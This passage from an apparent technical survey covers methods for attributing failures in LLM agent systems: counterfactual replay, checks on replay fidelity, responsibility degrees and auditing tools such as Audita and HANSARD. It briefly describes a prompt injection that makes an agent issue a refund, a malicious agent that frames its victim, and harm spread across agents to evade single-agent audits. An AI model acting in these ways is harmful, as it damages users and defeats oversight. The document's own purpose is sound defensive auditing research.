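Scores on injected errors may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method finds failures that agents produce on their own. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The injected and natural failures also came from different mixes of tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

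### Redrawing one decision

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah published in June 2026, tests a step by changing it and running the agent forward. Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The money leaves at the third step, but that step only carries out the decision made at the second. The method offers five interventions on a step:

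- draw the agent's action again from the same policy
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the agent sees
- switch to a different model from that step onwards

Attribution relies mainly on redrawing the agent's action at a chosen step, because this doesn't require anyone to know the right action. Everything before the step stays as recorded, the agent decides again, and the run continues to its end. Repeating this many times gives a failure rate to compare with the recorded failure.

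Redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. For example, suppose a three-step run fails only if the second step goes wrong, which happens 40% of the time, and that it went wrong in the recorded run. Redrawing the second step cuts the failure rate from 100% to 40%. Redrawing the first step has the same effect, even though that step is irrelevant, because the second step is redrawn too. Redrawing the third step leaves the failure rate at 100%.

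Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which a redraw still changes the failure rate by an amount whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the example, this correctly identifies the second step. But the last step at which a run can be saved isn't always the step where the first mistake occurred. Suppose a fourth agent checks the result and catches errors 30% of the time. Redrawing the check would save 30% of the failed runs, so Shah's rule would select the checker, while the Who&When definition would select the second step. A developer might want to repair either step.

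Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah tested this case with a synthetic model that also had a third, irrelevant step. The total effect was 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). Redrawing the later step prevents 70% of failures. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so it prevents 91%. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

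The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging each step's contribution over every possible ordering of the steps. The correct shares are 0.455 for each of the two steps and zero for the third, and Shah's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. This test and a similar one for a single pivotal step used synthetic models with a known structure. They show that the calculations work when replay works, but Shah reports no accuracy figures for failures of real agents.

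### Repairing a step and resuming

Other methods correct a suspected mistake and see whether the run then succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compare several of them:

- DoVer edits a plan or a message at a saved step and resumes.
- REFLECT adds a repair message to the recorded conversation and runs the agent again.
- CausalFlow replaces a step and runs the later ones where it can. Elsewhere, it predicts their results.
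- TraceElephant replays the run up to the suspected step, changes that step's input and observes three more steps.

*AgenTracer* uses replays and injected faults to label failures, then trains a small model on the labels. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and replays the user's later messages as recorded. This keeps the comparison simple, but a real user might have answered the new reply differently. Replaying one agent against the recorded messages of its teammates has the same drawback, because it removes the influence that a multi-agent audit is meant to measure.

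Wang and colleagues have a model correct the steps up to a certain point and then estimate how the run would have ended, rather than running it again. This takes little compute, and it raised step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27%. But the model's estimate may be wrong, and the method requires the correct answer to the task.

In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined 100 failed runs of MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes software, and traced 83 of the failures to flawed intermediate output. After they corrected that output by hand, 78 of those 83 runs succeeded. However, a successful repair doesn't prove that the flawed output caused the failure, because the run might have succeeded on a second try anyway, or the repair might have given the agents extra help.

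The parked robot example shows how much luck can contribute to a failure. Suppose we go back to the moment before A decided and replay events from there, letting chance vary. B escapes damage 93% of the time if A drives on and 78% of the time if A parks again. The total effect of parking is the difference, 15 percentage points. Looking only at the 93% would make parking seem decisive, because it leaves out how often B escapes even when A parks.

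In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) score a proposed fix by comparing it with a placebo. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. They restore the state before that step, execute the replacement, and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then do the same with the agent's original action as the placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action. They delete any free text in the replacement so the model can't use it to pass the agent a plan.

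They tested 13 models on 62 failures from a simulated back office of an online shop, where a single agent handled refunds, recalls and stock. They chose failures that the agent rarely escaped on its own, and the placebo succeeded only 3.5% of the time. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

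Forcing a strong model to replace the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. By contrast, Canale and Soulis cite work showing that always blaming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing labeled benchmarks, but close to chance on failures where replay can confirm which step was decisive.

A good score shows that a model found a repair that works, but not necessarily at the earliest mistake. The score also doesn't show that the model would have prevented the failure. In a second test, models watched runs as they unfolded and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst of the five models that took this second test, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same failures.

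### Checking that the replay matches the original

All these methods assume that the restored run is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 intermediate states of a benchmark in which tools fail at random. They restored five copies from a snapshot of each state, with identical data and the same random seed. A fixed program then continued each run, so no language model could add randomness. The copies matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

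The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers. The live run had already used some of the stream, so the copies did not draw the same numbers that it drew next. We would expect about 11 and 20 mismatches with completely independent random numbers, so sharing a seed had made almost no difference. Saving and restoring the position removed every mismatch. Rebuilding each state by rerunning the recorded steps from the start also worked. The final grade was the same in every condition, so a developer who checked only the grade would have missed the problem.

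The choice of what to compare makes a large difference. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They ran the agents' recorded code again, first with the declared settings and then with the random-number generator reset before every interaction. The number of runs that matched the original was:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
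|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and grade | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and grade | 66 | 70 |
| Grade only | 70 | 70 |

Most mismatches in printed output were differences in the text about when login tokens expire. They didn't affect recorded code, but a live model might act differently after reading different text.

Two versions of a run can pass every check and still differ in their hidden state. Liu and Lu found a run that passed all three checks under both settings, and added the same few instructions to the end of each version. The instructions logged the agent out and then tried to create a playlist with its first login token. With the declared settings, each login had produced a new token, so the first one still worked and the playlist appeared. With the generator reset, every login had produced the same token, so logging out cancelled it and the app refused the request.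 The result of testing a repair at that point would have depended on which version the developer used.

The most useful check is to replay the run with nothing changed and compare it with the original step by step. Comparing replays only with each other isn't enough, because they can all differ from the original in the same way. If the agents are still learning, the developer also needs each agent's weights and memory from the point where the replay starts.

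It may be impossible to replay a commercial model exactly. Shah notes that hosted models can respond differently to the same input even at the setting that should remove randomness, because rounding depends on how the server groups requests. A local model can replay exactly if it uses a fixed seed and handles one request at a time. Otherwise, the developer has to run the changed and unchanged versions many times and compare their failure rates. This measures the average effect from that point on, but not what would have happened in the original case with the same luck, which for the parked robot was the choice between 0.70 and 0.83.

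Restoring the random stream doesn't fully solve that problem either. If B takes the aisle instead of the ramp, it may use more or fewer random numbers on the way, so the number that originally determined the damage may now determine something else. Giving each agent and each type of event its own stream reduces these mismatches.

### When removing any one agent changes nothing

Suppose A and C are both parked in the aisle, and either alone would have sent B up the ramp. A developer who replays the run without A, then again without C, would see B go up the ramp both times and conclude that neither agent had any effect.

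The theory of actual causation addresses such cases. Lyu and colleagues set out its three conditions for calling an event a cause of an outcome:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. With some other facts of the case held fixed, changing the event would have changed the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Versions of the theory differ on the second condition. The original definition by Halpern and Pearl lets the investigator set the other facts to values they didn't have. We can imagine C away from the aisle, where A's parking would make the difference, so A's parking is a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision allows only actual values. C has to stay parked, so A's parking isn't a cause on its own, but the two robots' parking together is.

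Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, from 2004, turns the original version into a number:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the event becomes decisive. Here, only C has to move before A's parking matters, so A's responsibility is 1/2, as is C's. In the corridor that two large shelves block, A and B each have a responsibility of 1 when they carry the only large shelves. If C carries one too, all three have a responsibility of 1/2. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, because each one measures how close an agent came to being decisive and not its share of the damage.

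An agent's degree of responsibility becomes very small when many agents jointly cause the harm. Suppose 100 robots each carry a heavy shelf across a floor that cracks under the weight of 60 or more loaded robots. Removing one robot would prevent the crack only if 40 others were already absent, so each robot has a responsibility of 1/41, or about 0.02. An auditor who ignored every agent below 0.05 would find none of them responsible, although together they caused all the damage.

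*HANSARD* and Audita, the system that Du and Chen propose, both use the 2015 revision, but they disagree about the degree of responsibility. According to *HANSARD*, the formula no longer applies, because the investigator never sets a fact to a value it didn't have. It reports the number of agents whose inaction had to be held fixed instead. Du and Chen recover a degree by also counting the members of the joint cause:

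responsibility = 1 / (members of the joint cause + facts held fixed)

For A and C together, this is 1 / (2 + 0) = 1/2, as before. A would also score 1/2 if C had not parked but would have done so if A hadn't, because the investigator then has to hold C's inaction fixed.

The contingent effect in *HANSARD* identifies A as a cause if C was only standing by. But if C was also parked, holding C's parking fixed leaves the aisle blocked, so A and C both have an effect of zero. In *HANSARD*, only the whole-group measure reveals the problem, reaching its maximum of 1. Audita would name A and C as a joint cause because it searches over groups as well as individuals.

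With 100 robots on the floor, a developer who tried every group of 41 would need more than 10²⁸ replays. These robots are interchangeable, so testing one group of each size would be enough, but that shortcut doesn't work for agents with different roles. *HANSARD* therefore limits its search over groups and reports the limit, so that developers don't treat a failure to find a cause as clearing any agent.

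*HANSARD* also warns that someone could evade single-agent tests by deliberately spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents. Designers can produce the same pattern innocently when they add backups for reliability, so a high value for the group is a reason to investigate but not evidence of intent.

Joint causes seem to be common in practice. Lyu and colleagues introduced errors into the intermediate output of code-writing teams. In 78.8% of cases, the stated programming language affected whether the final program was correct only when they also changed other parts of the output, so testing each part separately would have missed the effect.

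### Causing harm and being to blame

An agent can cause harm while following every rule. If the rules allow A to park and require B to stay off the ramp, A's parking may still be a cause of the damage, but B is the one that broke a rule. An agent can also breach a duty without affecting the outcome. Audita therefore reports four things separately for each agent: which duties it had, whether it breached them, whether its conduct caused the outcome, and how serious the harm was.

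Separating causation from culpability also protects agents from being framed. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that issues a harmful command only after receiving a message from its victim, and otherwise behaves well. The victim's message is then a cause of the harm, and an accurate replay would confirm that the harm would not have happened without it. But the victim has breached no duty, so Audita can't find it culpable.

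Verdicts on blame depend heavily on which duties are applied. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Auditors should therefore report the duties they applied, just as they should report the default used to calculate a harm figure.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving school maths problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. They introduced faults and confirmed the correct attributions by replay. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, so a label naming one culprit would have been incomplete. They measured error as the total gap between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility:

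| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reading the log | 0.589 |
| Replay with one step changed | 0.408 |
| Audita without its rules about duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita | 0.159 |

Without the duties, Audita did no better than replaying single steps. The correct answers in this test also took duties into account, which put the purely causal methods at a disadvantage, so the results don't show that Audita is better at finding causes. With the smallest of the three models tested, the Shapley value was more accurate (0.041 compared with 0.111).

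Audita made no errors on CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents that Du and Chen based on public accident records. The simulator is deterministic, and the correct answers come from the same theory of causation that Audita uses, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed. A test on 300 accidents that were nobody's fault was more informative. Audita identified no culprit in any of them, while language models given the logs named one every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

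*HANSARD* is a design without an implementation or experiments. Its main contribution on blame is a set of rules for what evidence each kind of claim requires. Interpreting the log alone can only suggest hypotheses. Describing what happened requires a sealed log with proof that nothing is missing. Claiming a cause also requires replays, with their margins of error, and naming a responsible person or company further requires confirmation from independent records. *HANSARD* assigns accountability according to who could have foreseen the harm and who could have stopped it. It leaves the verdict to people, citing a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched human judgements.

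Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: that every component can be rerun exactly, that nobody steals the keys agents use to sign messages, and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. The parked robot example violates the third assumption. A never sends B a message, and B changes its route because it sees A in the aisle. Unless B's sensor readings are also recorded, the record would contain no evidence that A was involved.
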